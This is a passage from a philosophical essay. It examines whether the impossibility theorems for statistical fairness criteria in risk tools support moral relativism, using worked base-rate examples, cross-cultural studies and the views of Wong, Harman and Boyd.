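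Even if cultures do favour different criteria, the conflict would remain after each adopted its own. Suppose two countries both have the base rates of groups A and B, and one chooses predictive parity while the other chooses equal error rates. The first will use the equal-PPV tool and accept unequal false positive rates. The second will use the equal-error tool and accept flags that are less reliable in group B. In each country, someone will still have grounds for the complaint that the country decided to overrule.

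Another difficulty arises when members of different cultures use the same system. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) considers systems that would predict what treatment incapacitated patients would want, though no hospital uses one yet. Among other things, they would recommend do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have such an order, which Ahmad attributes to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. Here culture helps produce the unequal base rates that make the criteria conflict.

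Suppose 300 of every 1,000 patients in one community want a DNR order, compared with 200 of every 1,000 in another. The hospital can't apply demographic parity to one community and equalized odds to the other, because each criterion compares the two. If it chose demographic parity and recommended orders for 250 of every 1,000 patients in each community, then even if it knew everyone's wishes, it would fail to recommend an order for 50 patients in the first community who wanted one and would recommend one for 50 in the second who didn't. Ahmad warns that enforcing parity without understanding why the groups differ could erase real moral differences between them.

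A reader could conclude from several of Ahmad's remarks, taken together, that adapting a system to each culture would resolve the conflict between fairness criteria. He writes that notions of fairness are often incompatible, that Western bioethics fits well with equal opportunity or with treating similar individuals alike, and that a universal metric could impose Western individualism on everyone. He proposes "ethical localization", which means adapting a system's settings, explanations and consent procedures to a community's values. But he never claims that this would make the incompatible criteria compatible. It could help with other questions, such as whether doctors should consult the whole family before acting on a prediction.

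Ahmad also gives a reason for weighing errors differently that has little to do with culture. A mistaken DNR recommendation can lead to death, whereas doctors or relatives can still review a case the system missed. This supports NIST's point that standards may change with the application, so a hospital and a bank in the same city might reasonably choose different fairness targets.

### Dismissing cultural difference as mathematics

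Culture still matters once the theorem is understood, because the proofs start from groups, outcomes and predictions that somebody has already chosen and counted, and culture affects all of these. Much of the evidence in Sambasivan and colleagues' study of India concerns this earlier stage. They interviewed 36 experts, mainly researchers, activists and lawyers, who had all spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Such a sample is well suited to finding problems that an audit designed for the United States would miss, though it can't show what Indians in general consider fair.

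The most obvious difference between societies is which groups an audit needs to compare. An audit that compares people only by race and gender will not reveal discrimination by caste, the inherited social rank that affects many Indians' education, work and marriage. Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and Adivasis, who belong to Indigenous peoples, together made up 34 percent of India's prisoners awaiting trial in 2015 but 25 percent of its population. A tool could discriminate against them without caste data, because surnames and occupations often indicate caste. At the Internet Governance Forum session, the technology policy researcher Tejaswita Kharel objected that discussions of AI bias rely on American cases such as COMPAS, where caste does not come up.

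Culture also affects what the records contain. In household surveys, male heads of household often answered on behalf of women, but interviewers recorded the answers as the women's own. Apps that rate the safety of neighbourhoods relied mainly on middle-class users, who tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, which could lead the police to patrol those areas more heavily. About half the population had no internet access at the time and left little trace in online data.

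Records of this kind can change the recorded base rates. One of the researchers interviewed found that women took out loans in the names of male relatives, and repaid them, because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women each take out a loan, and 80 of the men and 90 of the women repay. If half of the women's loans are in men's names, with the same repayment rate as the rest, the lender's records will show 150 loans to men, of which 125 were repaid, and 50 loans to women, of which 45 were repaid. The recorded gap in repayment rates is then about 7 percentage points instead of 10, although the same loans were repaid. Chouldechova's identity holds for both the recorded and the true figures, so the lender can't use it to check whether the records are accurate.

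Finally, people may object to using statistics to settle a question at all. Sambasivan and colleagues ask whether being "data-driven" is compatible with local values, and Barcomb and colleagues defend a community's right to refuse algorithmic decisions altogether. A tool that meets all three criteria will not satisfy someone who believes that only a family or a council of elders should decide a matter. Relatedly, NIST warns that a system with balanced predictions may still be unfair, for example because disabled people cannot use it.

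### A test with two questions

To tell how much of a dispute comes from mathematics and how much from values, we need to know whether base rates differ between the groups and whether the parties would rank the criteria differently given the same facts. These questions are independent, so four combinations of answers are possible.

Suppose a company wants to sell a risk tool to the courts of two countries, each with groups A and B. The table shows what happens in each case:

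| | Both countries put equal error rates first | One country puts equal error rates first, the other predictive parity |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal base rates** (40% in both groups) | One tool can meet all three criteria, and nobody has to give anything up. | The countries disagree, but the same tool can satisfy both. |
| **Unequal base rates** (50% and 30%) | Both countries choose the equal-error tool and accept that its flags are less reliable in group B. | The first country chooses the equal-error tool and the second chooses the equal-PPV tool. |

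The countries need different tools only when base rates differ between groups and the countries also hold different values. The mistaken argument is most tempting when base rates differ but the countries share the same values, because the criteria visibly conflict and it is easy to assume that the countries do too. If the countries' values differ but base rates are equal, they may not notice that they disagree until base rates change and they have to choose between criteria.

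The COMPAS dispute belongs in the bottom right cell if ProPublica and Northpointe would have kept defending different criteria after agreeing on all the facts. If both had put equal error rates first, it would have belonged in the bottom left. The test can't show whether a difference in values is cultural, because two neighbours can differ in their values just as two countries can.

The same tool can also belong in different rows depending on which groups we compare. Suppose 40 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women in a country reoffend, but the rates for two castes are 50 and 30 percent. A court that compared only men and women would find no difference in base rates and might assume it faced no trade-off.

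## What the mistake does to the argument for relativism

Philosophers have used moral disagreement as evidence against objective moral truth since antiquity. Fairness is a promising example for this argument because cultures do differ over it. But anyone who counts the impossibility results as further evidence of cultural disagreement will overrate the argument, and may expect relativism to solve problems it can't.

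### The argument from disagreement

Applied to fairness, the argument runs:

1. Cultures make different judgements about what is fair.
2. Some of these differences are fundamental, meaning that they would remain if everyone agreed on the relevant non-moral facts and reasoned without error.
3. The best explanation of the fundamental differences is that no culture-independent fact settles them.
4. Therefore, some questions about fairness have no culture-independent answer.

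The first premise alone proves little. Wong, himself a relativist, points out in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023) that people can disagree about a question with a single correct answer, for instance because they lack the evidence to settle it. The premise about fundamental differences excludes such cases.

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of the premise about explanation in 1977, when he argued that moral codes vary because they reflect ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this more plausible than the idea that most societies had tried to perceive objective values and failed badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that his explanation is compatible with the existence of moral facts. It explains people's beliefs without mentioning such facts, but that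 doesn't imply that there are none. To conclude that there are none, philosophers need a further assumption, such as that people would agree about moral facts if they thought about them in good enough conditions. Disagreement that persisted in those conditions would then count against the existence of moral facts.

Even the full argument does not establish metaethical relativism, because someone who accepts its conclusion could decide that the questions have no answer. Stich, Rose and Machery, in *Relativism & Experimental Philosophy*, describe relativism as a way to avoid that result by making moral truth relative to some feature of the people involved. This claim needs its own defence, and so does the claim that we should tolerate practices that other cultures think right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers deny that relativism implies we should tolerate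 them.

### Evidence from the bargaining games

*Moral realism and cross-cultural normative diversity* (Machery, Kelly and Stich, 2005) applies the argument above to the games that Henrich and colleagues ran in 15 small-scale societies. It defends moderate moral anti-realism, the view that for at least some moral issues there is no fact about what is right or wrong. This is the argument's conclusion without the step to relative truth.

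Machery and colleagues draw a comparison with people who think the earth is flat. That disagreement casts no doubt on whether the earth has a shape, because rational people who saw all the evidence would agree. They concede that clear examples of moral disagreements that would remain under those conditions are hard to find, and they offer the games as one.

Machery and colleagues reason by elimination. An offer can depend on self-interest, guesses about what the other player expects, attitudes to risk and ideas of fairness. Henrich and colleagues' analysis suggested that neither these guesses nor attitudes to risk could fully explain why offers varied so much between societies. Behaviour also varied in the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. Machery and colleagues conclude that people in these societies divide a windfall differently because they disagree about how to divide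 one fairly.

Their main opponent is Richard Boyd, who in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) defended the view that there are objective moral facts. He believed that agreement on non-moral issues, in which he included theological ones, "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about the moral issues of ordinary life. He compared moral inquiry to social science. The subject is complicated, class interests distort people's conclusions, and each culture learns from different social experiments. Two cultures might therefore be unable to resolve a disagreement with the methods they currently share, even if the question had an objective answer.

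Machery and colleagues reply that the games are too simple for hidden factual disagreements. The researchers explained the rules, let people practise and checked that they understood them. Since everyone had the same facts, it is unclear which factual disagreement could explain the results.

This reply is good as far as the rules go, but players who understand the rules can still have different beliefs about the situation. An Au or Gnau player might have refused a generous offer because he expected someone to demand repayment, or because he thought it wrong to keep a large gift without repaying it, even if nobody could ever ask. Only the second reason is a moral one, and we can't tell from the refusal alone which reason he had.

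The later experiment with spectators in 60 countries avoids only some of these problems. Tungodden's remark that some cultures do not recognise luck describes the kind of partly religious disagreement Boyd had in mind.

The two sides are also closer than they seem. In Boyd's theory, "good" refers to a cluster of human needs, and satisfying one usually helps to satisfy the rest. When these needs conflict, there may be no definite answer about which option is better. Boyd therefore accepts that a few real moral questions have no definite answer, and moderate anti-realism requires only that some such questions exist. The two sides still disagree about how common these questions are, and whether dividing a windfall is one of them. The game results are strong enough to support Machery and colleagues' minimum conclusion, which is that realists can no longer simply assume that moral disagreements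 always rest on factual ones.

### Other evidence of fundamental disagreement

Other philosophers have looked for fundamental disagreement in attitudes to violence in the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found that white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to consider violence an extremely justified response to an insult. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes one test in which employers heard from fictitious job applicants with criminal convictions. Southern employers were more sympathetic to a man who had killed someone in a brawl over his fiancée than to one who had stolen a car to help his family. Northern employers showed no such difference.

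Fraser and Hauser (2010), in *The Argument from Disagreement and the Role of Cross-Cultural Empirical Data*, doubted that findings like these could settle the matter. One problem, as Fitzpatrick reports, is that Southerners may be more willing to forgive violence without thinking it more permissible. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence about fairness, because what people do or tolerate doesn't always show what they think is right.

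Fraser and Hauser preferred to test whether people everywhere draw the same moral distinctions. Their example is a study by Hauser and Abarbanell of Tseltal-speaking Mayans in rural Chiapas, Mexico. Internet users in industrialised societies judged it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow it by, say, failing to warn the victim, but the Mayan participants did not. Fraser and Hauser consider this a plausible case of fundamental disagreement.

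Abarbanell and Hauser's own explanation makes the case less convincing. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, they thought the result probably reflected the close-knit relationships and obligations of village life. If villagers owe one another warnings, someone who stays silent breaks a duty, and an American might judge a silent lifeguard just as harshly. The two groups could then share a principle and apply it in different circumstances, a possibility that Wong (1998) discusses in *Descriptive relativism*. Stich and colleagues also mention a very large unpublished study that found little evidence that the distinction's importance varies between cultures.

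Stich and Machery, who had both written the 2005 commentary, were more cautious in this later work. They reviewed experiments on people's judgements about imaginary cases and concluded that these were not yet convincing evidence that underlying moral principles vary. Few of the researchers had checked whether participants also differed in non-moral beliefs. One team that did check asked Chinese and American students about a town whose authorities frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The Chinese students tended to approve and the Americans did not, although both groups gave similar answers to factual questions about who would suffer.

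Fitzpatrick thinks even such results leave realists with a good reply. Both groups of students seem to value individual liberty and social harmony, and to differ over how to balance them. Their answers were also probably quick intuitions, whereas many realists think people discover moral truths by reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. People who have not tried this might still come to agree if they did. The Glasgow study of fairness measures gives some support to this caution, since some participants changed their priorities after learning that the measures can conflict.

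### The theorem as a premise

Now suppose that someone replaces the premise that cultures judge fairness differently with Chouldechova's result:

1*. Predictive parity and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in special cases.

The conflict between statistical fairness criteria is far more certain than anything we know about the Au or the Machiguenga, because it has a proof. But it is a relation between propositions about a tool and involves nobody's judgements. The next premise in the argument for relativism is that some of the differences would remain if everyone agreed on the facts. That premise doesn't apply here, because nobody has yet disagreed.

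A fundamental disagreement is a conflict between people that would remain even if they all had the same facts and reasoned perfectly. The criteria would also still conflict under those conditions, which is why it is tempting to substitute the theorem for a fundamental disagreement. But people who reasoned perfectly from the same facts might all agree about which criterion to give up.

Stich and colleagues say that relativists also need the alternatives to be incompatible, so that nobody can coherently accept more than one at a time. The theorem doesn't show this, because a person can coherently want a tool to meet both predictive parity and equal error rates as far as possible. It does imply that if one country demands the first and another demands the second, they usually can't share a tool when base rates differ. But we would still need evidence that the two countries make these demands.

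#### Disputes that turn on facts

A relativist could drop the theorem and point to actual disputes over the criteria. Unlike the theorem, these disputes involve people's judgements, but many depend on facts. Suppose two officials both want equal false negative rates and are assessing the equal-PPV tool from the example of groups A and B. The tool flags 400 of the 500 people in group A whom the police arrest again, and 240 of the 300 in group B. The first official treats arrests as an accurate record of offending, and finds that the tool misses 20 percent of reoffenders in each group.

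Her colleague believes that 500 people reoffend in each group, but that the police catch all of them in group A and only 300 in group B. If the tool flags the 200 uncaught reoffenders at the same rate as other people who were not arrested, it misses 243 of group B's 500 reoffenders, or 49 percent. The officials apply the same criterion but reach opposite verdicts. Surveys of crime victims might show which official is right, so their disagreement is not fundamental.

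Some disputes are different. Long and his critics, for example, could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Some philosophers, including Brian Leiter, think disagreement among philosophers is the best evidence against moral facts, because philosophers come closest to ideal conditions for moral reasoning. If Leiter is right, the debate about fairness criteria may be evidence that no moral fact settles it. But the philosophers in that debate share an intellectual tradition, so their disagreement is no reason to think the answer is relative to culture.

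#### Overstating the evidence

Suppose someone initially thinks it 50 percent likely that some questions about fairness have no culture-independent answer, and judges the game results to be three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. Her confidence should rise to 75 percent. If she then treats the theorem as further evidence of the same strength, it rises to 90 percent. If she instead counts each of the three pairwise conflicts between calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity separately, it reaches 99 percent. It should have stayed at 75 percent, because the theorems hold whether or not fairness has culture-independent answers.

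### A duty that no court can meet

Relativism is also less useful for resolving the conflict than it may seem. In the earlier example, a country's citizens all want the courts' risk tool to have predictive parity, equalized odds and demographic parity. If moral judgements are true relative to a culture's convictions, then relative to this culture the courts ought to meet each of the three criteria. Two widely held principles then lead to a contradiction. The first is that anyone who ought to do several things ought to do all of them together, so the courts ought to use a tool that meets all three criteria. The second is that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, no useful tool meets all three criteria, so the courts have no duty to use one.

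The courts could avoid the conflict between the criteria by giving up prediction. In the long run, the country could also try to equalize the base rates, for instance by helping more people in group A avoid reoffending. But a judge who has to use a prediction tool tomorrow can do neither.

A relativist could answer that cultures can contain real dilemmas, in which every choice is wrong. A relativist could also treat each criterion as a consideration that others can outweigh. This removes the contradiction, but the courts then need to know how much weight to give each criterion, which the citizens have never decided. A more promising answer is that moral truth depends on what the members of a culture would accept after careful reflection. Once the citizens heard the proof, they might rank the criteria, which would give the courts a duty they could meet.

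That is a reasonable form of relativism, but it gives the relativist no advantage over the realist. A realist who thought that fairness objectively required all three criteria would face the same contradiction and could respond in the same ways, using objective weights instead of the culture's own. For both views, the theorem rules out an absolute duty to meet all three criteria and leaves open how to rank them.

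This is a practical problem for a company that sets its fairness target by asking what a culture wants. If 90 percent of people in a survey endorse each criterion, the company has learned a good deal about the culture but cannot build a system that meets them all. To choose a target, it would have to ask which criterion people would give up.

### Relativising to smaller groups

A relativist can respond to disagreement inside a country by making moral truth relative to a smaller group. Kagan notes in *Relativism* that on this kind of view morality may vary between groups within the same society. Mackie likewise counted differences between classes and groups in a complex community among his evidence. On such a view, the dispute over COMPAS would be between the moral codes of a newsroom and a software company. If the journalists disagreed among themselves, the relativist could go further and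 make moral truth relative to each individual, a position philosophers often call subjectivism.

Relativism can resolve a conflict only if each side belongs to a different group or person. "People must drive on the left" is true in Britain and false in France, and the contradiction disappears once we say which country we mean. But the Broward County judge who wants both predictive parity and equal error rates isn't disagreeing with anyone else. Both demands are true relative to her, and she makes them about the same defendants at the same time, so the conflict remains.

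Going further would mean splitting the judge into two points of view, one for each criterion. The only reason to do that would be that the criteria conflict. But one person can want things that conflict, such as a cheap house and a large garden, without belonging to two cultures.

As the relativist retreats to smaller groups, comparisons between nations or societies become less relevant to the argument, although they were its original evidence. A court also has to use one tool for all the defendants it compares. If fairness were relative to individuals, the court's choice of tool could be fair relative to one defendant and unfair relative to another, and the court would still need some way to choose.

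### If people mean different things by "fair"

A relativist might answer that people from different cultures mean different things by "fair". Suppose it means having predictive parity in one country and having equal error rates in another. Someone from the first country calls the equal-PPV tool fair, and someone from the second calls it unfair. Both are right, because the tool has equal PPVs but unequal false positive rates.

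On this account, the two sides don't disagree, so the first premise of the argument from disagreement is false. Neither claim is true only relative to a culture, because anyone can calculate the tool's PPVs and error rates and get the same results. People differ only in which of these facts they use the word "fair" for.

Realists have used this point against relativism. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, argues that when communities have different moral concepts, one can accept that torture is "wrong" in its own sense and another can deny it in a different sense without inconsistency. Each may be describing its own subject correctly. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) approvingly quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's related question of why a lack of disagreement should show that two groups are not both expressing truths independent of anyone's mind.

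Still, the two people seem to have something to argue about, since they would recommend different tools if they had to choose one for the same court. The philosophers Terrence Horgan and Mark Timmons make a similar point with an imaginary planet whose inhabitants use the word "right" to decide how to act, as we do, but apply it to different actions. We would naturally think that we disagreed with them.

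One explanation is that such people are disputing which property the word "fair" ought to stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that "ought" may itself mean different things to them. A court still has to decide which tool to use, and changing the definition of "fair" does not settle that.

Some relativists don't rely on disagreement. Carol Rovane, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that different communities may live in separate moral worlds. Claims made in one world have no logical relation to claims made in another, yet nobody can embrace both. The impossibility results show that predictive parity and equal error rates don't belong to separate worlds in this sense, though the results may look like proof of such worlds because no tool can satisfy both criteria. Chouldechova could derive the conflict only because the two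 criteria are logically related. The judge can also embrace both as aims, though she can't fully achieve both.

### Could the theorem count against moral facts directly?

A relativist could argue, without appealing to cultures, that there is no fact about which tool is fair because fairness requires all three criteria and no tool can meet them all. It may follow that no tool is perfectly fair when base rates differ, but one tool could still be fairer than another. The equal-error tool is surely fairer than one that has the same error rates in group A but flags everyone in group B.

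Choosing between the equal-error tool and the equal-PPV tool is harder. A realist can say that one of them is objectively fairer and that we have yet to find out which. A realist who follows Boyd could also say that the question has no definite answer. Boyd did not write about statistical criteria, but they resemble the goods in his cluster, since a tool can meet them together when base rates are equal but usually can't when they differ. One objection is that competent people ought to notice when a question has no definite answer and stop arguing, yet philosophers still argue about fairness criteria. A relativist can say that the answer depends on the culture. The theorem is consistent with all these positions but implies none of them.

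### The evidence that remains

The theorem is not about cultures, but the case for relativism does not collapse without it. In the example with probabilities, removing the theorem lowers the person's confidence from 90 percent to 75, not to the 50 percent she started with. The game results are as strong as evidence as they were before anyone misused the theorem.

Machery and colleagues published their argument eleven years before the dispute over COMPAS, and it uses no statistical criterion. To refute it, a critic would have to address the games, perhaps by arguing that the players may have had different beliefs about the situation or might have changed their minds after more reflection. The critic could also accept that the disagreement is fundamental but deny that the absence of moral facts best explains it.

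Researchers could test the first of these objections by asking the Au and Gnau whether someone who accepts a large gift owes anything in return if the giver will never learn who took it. If players said no, their refusals would probably have come from expectations about repayment, and the case for fundamental disagreement would be weaker. If they said yes, and people elsewhere who understood the question said no, Boyd's explanation would be harder to defend.

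## How cultures can settle the same trade-off differently

When base rates differ, the theorems limit the tools any culture can choose from, and people's values affect the choice among those that remain. Two cultures can therefore settle the same conflict differently, even though no difference between them caused the conflict.

### Weighing the gaps

The equal-PPV, equal-error and equal-selection tools each eliminate one gap between groups A and B but leave others. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. The error column is the sum of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in false negative rates.

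| Tool | Gap in PPV | Gaps in error rates | Gap in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV | 0 | 11.4 | 20 |
| Equal error rates | 16.8 | 0 | 12 |
| Equal selection | 20 | 22.9 | 0 |

A society could choose among the tools by giving each column a weight for how much it minds that gap, multiplying each gap by its weight, and picking the tool with the lowest total. Three societies with different weights would get these totals:

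| Weights (PPV, error rates, selection) | Equal PPV | Equal error rates | Equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | **31.4** | 45.7 | 62.9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 31.4 | **28.8** | 42.9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 71.4 | 52.8 | **42.9** |

These societies have the same base rates, choose from the same tools, and care about all three gaps. They choose different tools only because they disagree about how much each gap matters.

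A society's favourite criterion is not enough to predict which tool it will choose. Suppose a society gives the PPV gap a weight of 1.1 and the other two gaps a weight of 1 each. It minds the PPV gap most but still chooses the equal-error tool, whose weighted gaps total 30.5, over the equal-PPV tool, which totals 31.4 because it does worse on the other two gaps. A survey of which criterion people prefer, like the one in China, France, Japan and the United States, can't detect this. Researchers would have to ask how large a gap in one measure people would accept to close a gap in another.

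The scoring rule is only an illustration, and a court would be unwise to adopt it. Its arithmetic contains value judgements. If we average the two error gaps instead of adding them, the society with equal weights switches to the equal-PPV tool, which then scores 25.7 against 28.8. The rule also ignores how many mistakes a tool makes, which many people would give some weight. The equal-PPV tool is wrong about 320 of the 2,000 people, the equal-error tool about 400 and the equal-selection tool about 480. A tool that flagged everybody would be wrong about 1,200, but the society with equal weights would prefer it to all three tools in the table because it would leave only a 20-point gap in PPV.

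### The same weights in different circumstances

A society with weights of 1.3, 1 and 1 chooses the equal-PPV tool, which scores 31.4 against 33.9 for the equal-error tool and 48.9 for the equal-selection tool. Another society could have the same weights but a base rate of 40 percent in group B instead of 30. Group A's results don't change, and each tool still correctly flags 80 percent of the people in group B who have the outcome, now 320 out of 400. The equal-PPV and equal-selection tools flag 400 people in group B, and the equal-error tool flags 440.

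| Tool | Gap in PPV | Gaps in error rates | Gap in share flagged | Total with weights 1.3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Equal error rates | 7.3 | 0 | 6 | **15.5** |
| Equal selection | 0 | 18.7 | 0 | 18.7 |

This society chooses the equal-error tool. The same switch happens with any PPV weight between about 1.15 and 1.47, if the other weights are 1. Two societies can therefore have exactly the same values and still need different fairness targets. Societies with different values can also choose the same tool. For example, societies with PPV weights of 1.3 and 2 both choose the equal-PPV tool when group B's base rate is 30 percent.

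An outsider who sees only which tool each society uses can't tell whether the societies' values differ. A better test is to ask people in each society which tool they would choose with the other society's base rates. At a base rate of 30 percent, both societies in this example would choose the equal-PPV tool.

Relativists accept that such cases don't support relativism. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, gives the example of Jack, who ought to pay George ten dollars, and Mary, who ought not. If Jack borrowed the money and Mary didn't, the same principle about debts applies to both. Harman was inclined to accept relativism, but he thought it required differences in what people ought to do that a more basic shared demand couldn't explain. In the case of the cultures, their shared weights explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about societies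 that disagree over polygamy but live in different conditions.

### Wong's pluralistic relativism

Societies that have the same base rates but weight the fairness criteria differently are a better example for relativists. David Wong is mainly interested in conflicts like this, in which both sides hold the same values but rank them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his theory in many respects the most sophisticated form of relativism so far.

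Wong begins with his own childhood as a Chinese American in the Midwest. His mother could not understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought responsibilities to others, especially family, mattered most. Half of him agreed with her, and the other half wanted to be free to pursue happiness. He also describes the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a girl in China learns about privacy from her American cousin and objects when her mother opens her mail. The mother is baffled that she should need permission. Wong thinks that people in such conflicts may accept that the other side's values are important and only give them a lower priority.

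According to a review of Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his argument for relativism starts from an experience he calls moral ambivalence. A person sees that someone she disagrees with is reasonable, and becomes less sure that her own view is uniquely right. Wong thinks the best explanation lies in what morality is for, which is to sustain cooperation and help individuals flourish. Human nature limits which moralities can do this. For example, because people are partly self-interested, every adequate morality has to include some norm of returning good for good. But several moralities can satisfy these limits, and each group's norms determine which priorities are true for its members. Wong concludes that there is no single true morality, though some moralities are false.

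In the example of the three tools, Wong's universal limits might rule out a weighting that ignored every mistake affecting group B but still allow both the weightings 2, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1. Members of the two societies could then disagree about which tool a court ought to use, and each could be right by their own society's standards.

The impossibility results support Wong's position in one respect. In a family quarrel about duty and freedom, we can always hope for an arrangement that gives both sides everything they want. The theorems rule this out for the statistical criteria, except in the special cases, so a society has to rank the criteria or find some other way to choose. But Wong needs every reasonable ranking to be as good as every other, and the theorems don't imply that.

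His appeal to ambivalence is also open to doubt. The reviewer suspects that few people become less certain of their moral views because others disagree, and that a prior leaning towards relativism may explain why some do. The reviewer is more persuaded by the other part of the argument, that facts about human nature limit what an adequate morality can be but do not single one out.

### Several permissible rankings

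A universalist, who believes in a single true morality, can accept much of this. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one morality could permit either of two options in some circumstances. For example, someone with a free evening may visit a sick friend or help at a shelter, and neither choice is wrong. Similarly, a universal morality might permit any weighting of the three gaps within certain limits. Two countries could then use different tools and both act rightly by the same standard.

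This differs from metaethical relativism, which Harman defines as the view that conflicting judgements about the same particular case can both be fully correct, excluding borderline cases. One person might say that a court must use the equal-PPV tool, while another says that the same court must use the equal-error tool. Both may be right if relativism is true, but if morality permits either tool, both are mistaken, because the court doesn't have to use one rather than the other. The fact that two countries use different tools is consistent with either view.

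Wong replies that groups can't leave these choices open, because people need common priorities to cooperate. He concludes that the priorities a group adopts become part of what makes a moral judgement true for its members. But a universal principle could achieve the same thing by requiring courts to follow whichever permissible weighting their society has properly adopted, just as drivers ought to keep to whichever side of the road the law designates. Harman says that the rules of the road don't make morality relative, and a universalist can say the same about these weightings.

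The same reply works for one of Wong's own examples. He thinks history can sometimes justify restricting speech, as in the many European countries that ban Holocaust denial. A universalist could treat this history as part of the circumstances to which a single principle about speech applies.

Other philosophers have taken positions in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty and equality are objective but have no common measure, and he rejected the label "relativism". On a view like his, there may be no correct answer to how many points of error-rate gap are as bad as one point of PPV gap. A stricter objectivist would say there is one, even if it is hard to know. Philippa Foot was closer to Wong. She thought some moral truths are objective, but that other judgements can be true by one society's standards, false by another's,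 and neither true nor false absolutely.

The weighting example is compatible with all these positions, so it can't help us decide between them. The choice matters less in practice than one might expect, because Wong and a universalist who permits several rankings would both let the two countries use different tools and would need reasons for ruling out some rankings.

### Arguments for particular priorities

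Manish Raghavan, who helped prove the theorem about calibrated scores, surveys such reasons in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* He reports no consensus, but most of the arguments he describes appeal to how a tool works or what it is for, so people in any culture can assess them.

Some arguments favour calibration. Specialists in risk assessment mostly hold that a tool should give decision makers accurate information and leave it to them to correct injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that error rates can change for irrelevant reasons. If 100 people at obviously high risk join group B, and the equal-PPV tool flags them all and 90 of them have the outcome, the group's false positive rate rises from 8.6 to 9.9 percent, although the tool treats everyone else as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel would look instead at the people close to the threshold, whose treatment depends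 on where it is set, and would weigh the costs and benefits of each decision.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects to calibration as a measure of fairness because it concerns what we should believe about people rather than how we act towards them. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because it indicates how a decision maker balances the two kinds of mistake. COMPAS does badly on this measure, with about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, compared with 0.76 among white defendants.

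Equal error rates don't always do better on Hellman's measure, however. The equal-PPV tool makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups. The equal-error tool has the same ratio in group A but makes 2.3 false positives for every false negative in group B. Someone who rejects calibration for Hellman's reasons might therefore still choose the equal-PPV tool.

Hardt and his co-authors argued that limiting differences in error rates has a practical benefit, because it encourages organisations to collect data that predict well for every group. Better data could improve the choice of tools later, but the argument doesn't settle which tool a court should use now.

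Raghavan also describes proposals to change how predictions are used. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that a high risk score should lead to support instead of blame. The theorems would still apply, since some people who needed support would not get it and others would get it without needing it. But wrongly offering someone help is less serious than wrongly jailing them, so a society might reasonably tolerate larger gaps in false positive rates.

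Bernard Harcourt would go further and exclude prediction from decisions about punishment, which he thinks should depend only on what people have done. Others want algorithms to redress injustice directly. Davis and colleagues propose that a hiring tool in the technology industry should give higher scores to women, trans and non-binary applicants, who are underrepresented in the data on past hiring. No weighting of the three gaps could express either proposal, so a consultation that offered people only the three tools would leave both out.

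### One metric everywhere

A company might use a tool to screen job applicants in several countries. The groups are again A and B, the outcome is being able to do the job well, and the tool flags the people it would shortlist. The simplest policy is to use one fairness metric everywhere. Outsiders could then easily compare the company's results across countries, and local managers could not choose whichever test their tool passed.

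Even one metric needs interpretation, though. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice, which it attributes to US law, of accepting a system if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is more than 80 percent of the other's. The equal-error tool shortlists 38 percent of group B and 50 percent of group A, a ratio of 76 percent, so it fails. If the tool rejected those percentages of each group instead of shortlisting them, the favourable rates would be 62 and 50 percent, and it would pass with a ratio of 81 percent. The company would have to decide whether it wanted to treat these cases differently.

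The two societies with weights of 1.3, 1 and 1 agree about fairness but need different metrics. If the company imposed predictive parity on both, it would choose the wrong tool for the society with base rates of 50 and 40 percent, judged by the values both societies share. Someone who believes that the same principles of fairness apply everywhere therefore has no general reason to support a single metric.

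### One metric per culture

The company could instead assign a metric to each culture. This might work for a while if it treated countries as cultures and never compared applicants from different countries. It would have to review the metrics whenever base rates changed, because people might then prefer a different tool even if their values stayed the same.

The policy fails when the groups the company compares are themselves cultures. Suppose that groups A and B are two communities applying for the same jobs in one city, and that members of A favour predictive parity while those of B favour equal error rates. As with the hospital's DNR recommendations, the company can't give each community its own criterion.

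Trying to compromise by taking each group's results from the tool that group prefers would always produce group B's preferred tool, because group A's results are the same under the equal-PPV and equal-error tools. Group A's preference would make no difference. For example, if group A preferred the equal-PPV tool and group B preferred the equal-error tool, the method would give the equal-error tool, and if they swapped preferences, it would give the equal-PPV tool.

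Other combinations can leave both groups dissatisfied. If group A favours equal selection and group B favours equal error rates, this method shortlists 40 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B. It misses 36 percent of the qualified people in group A and 20 percent of those in group B. Neither criterion is met, though the selection rates are close.

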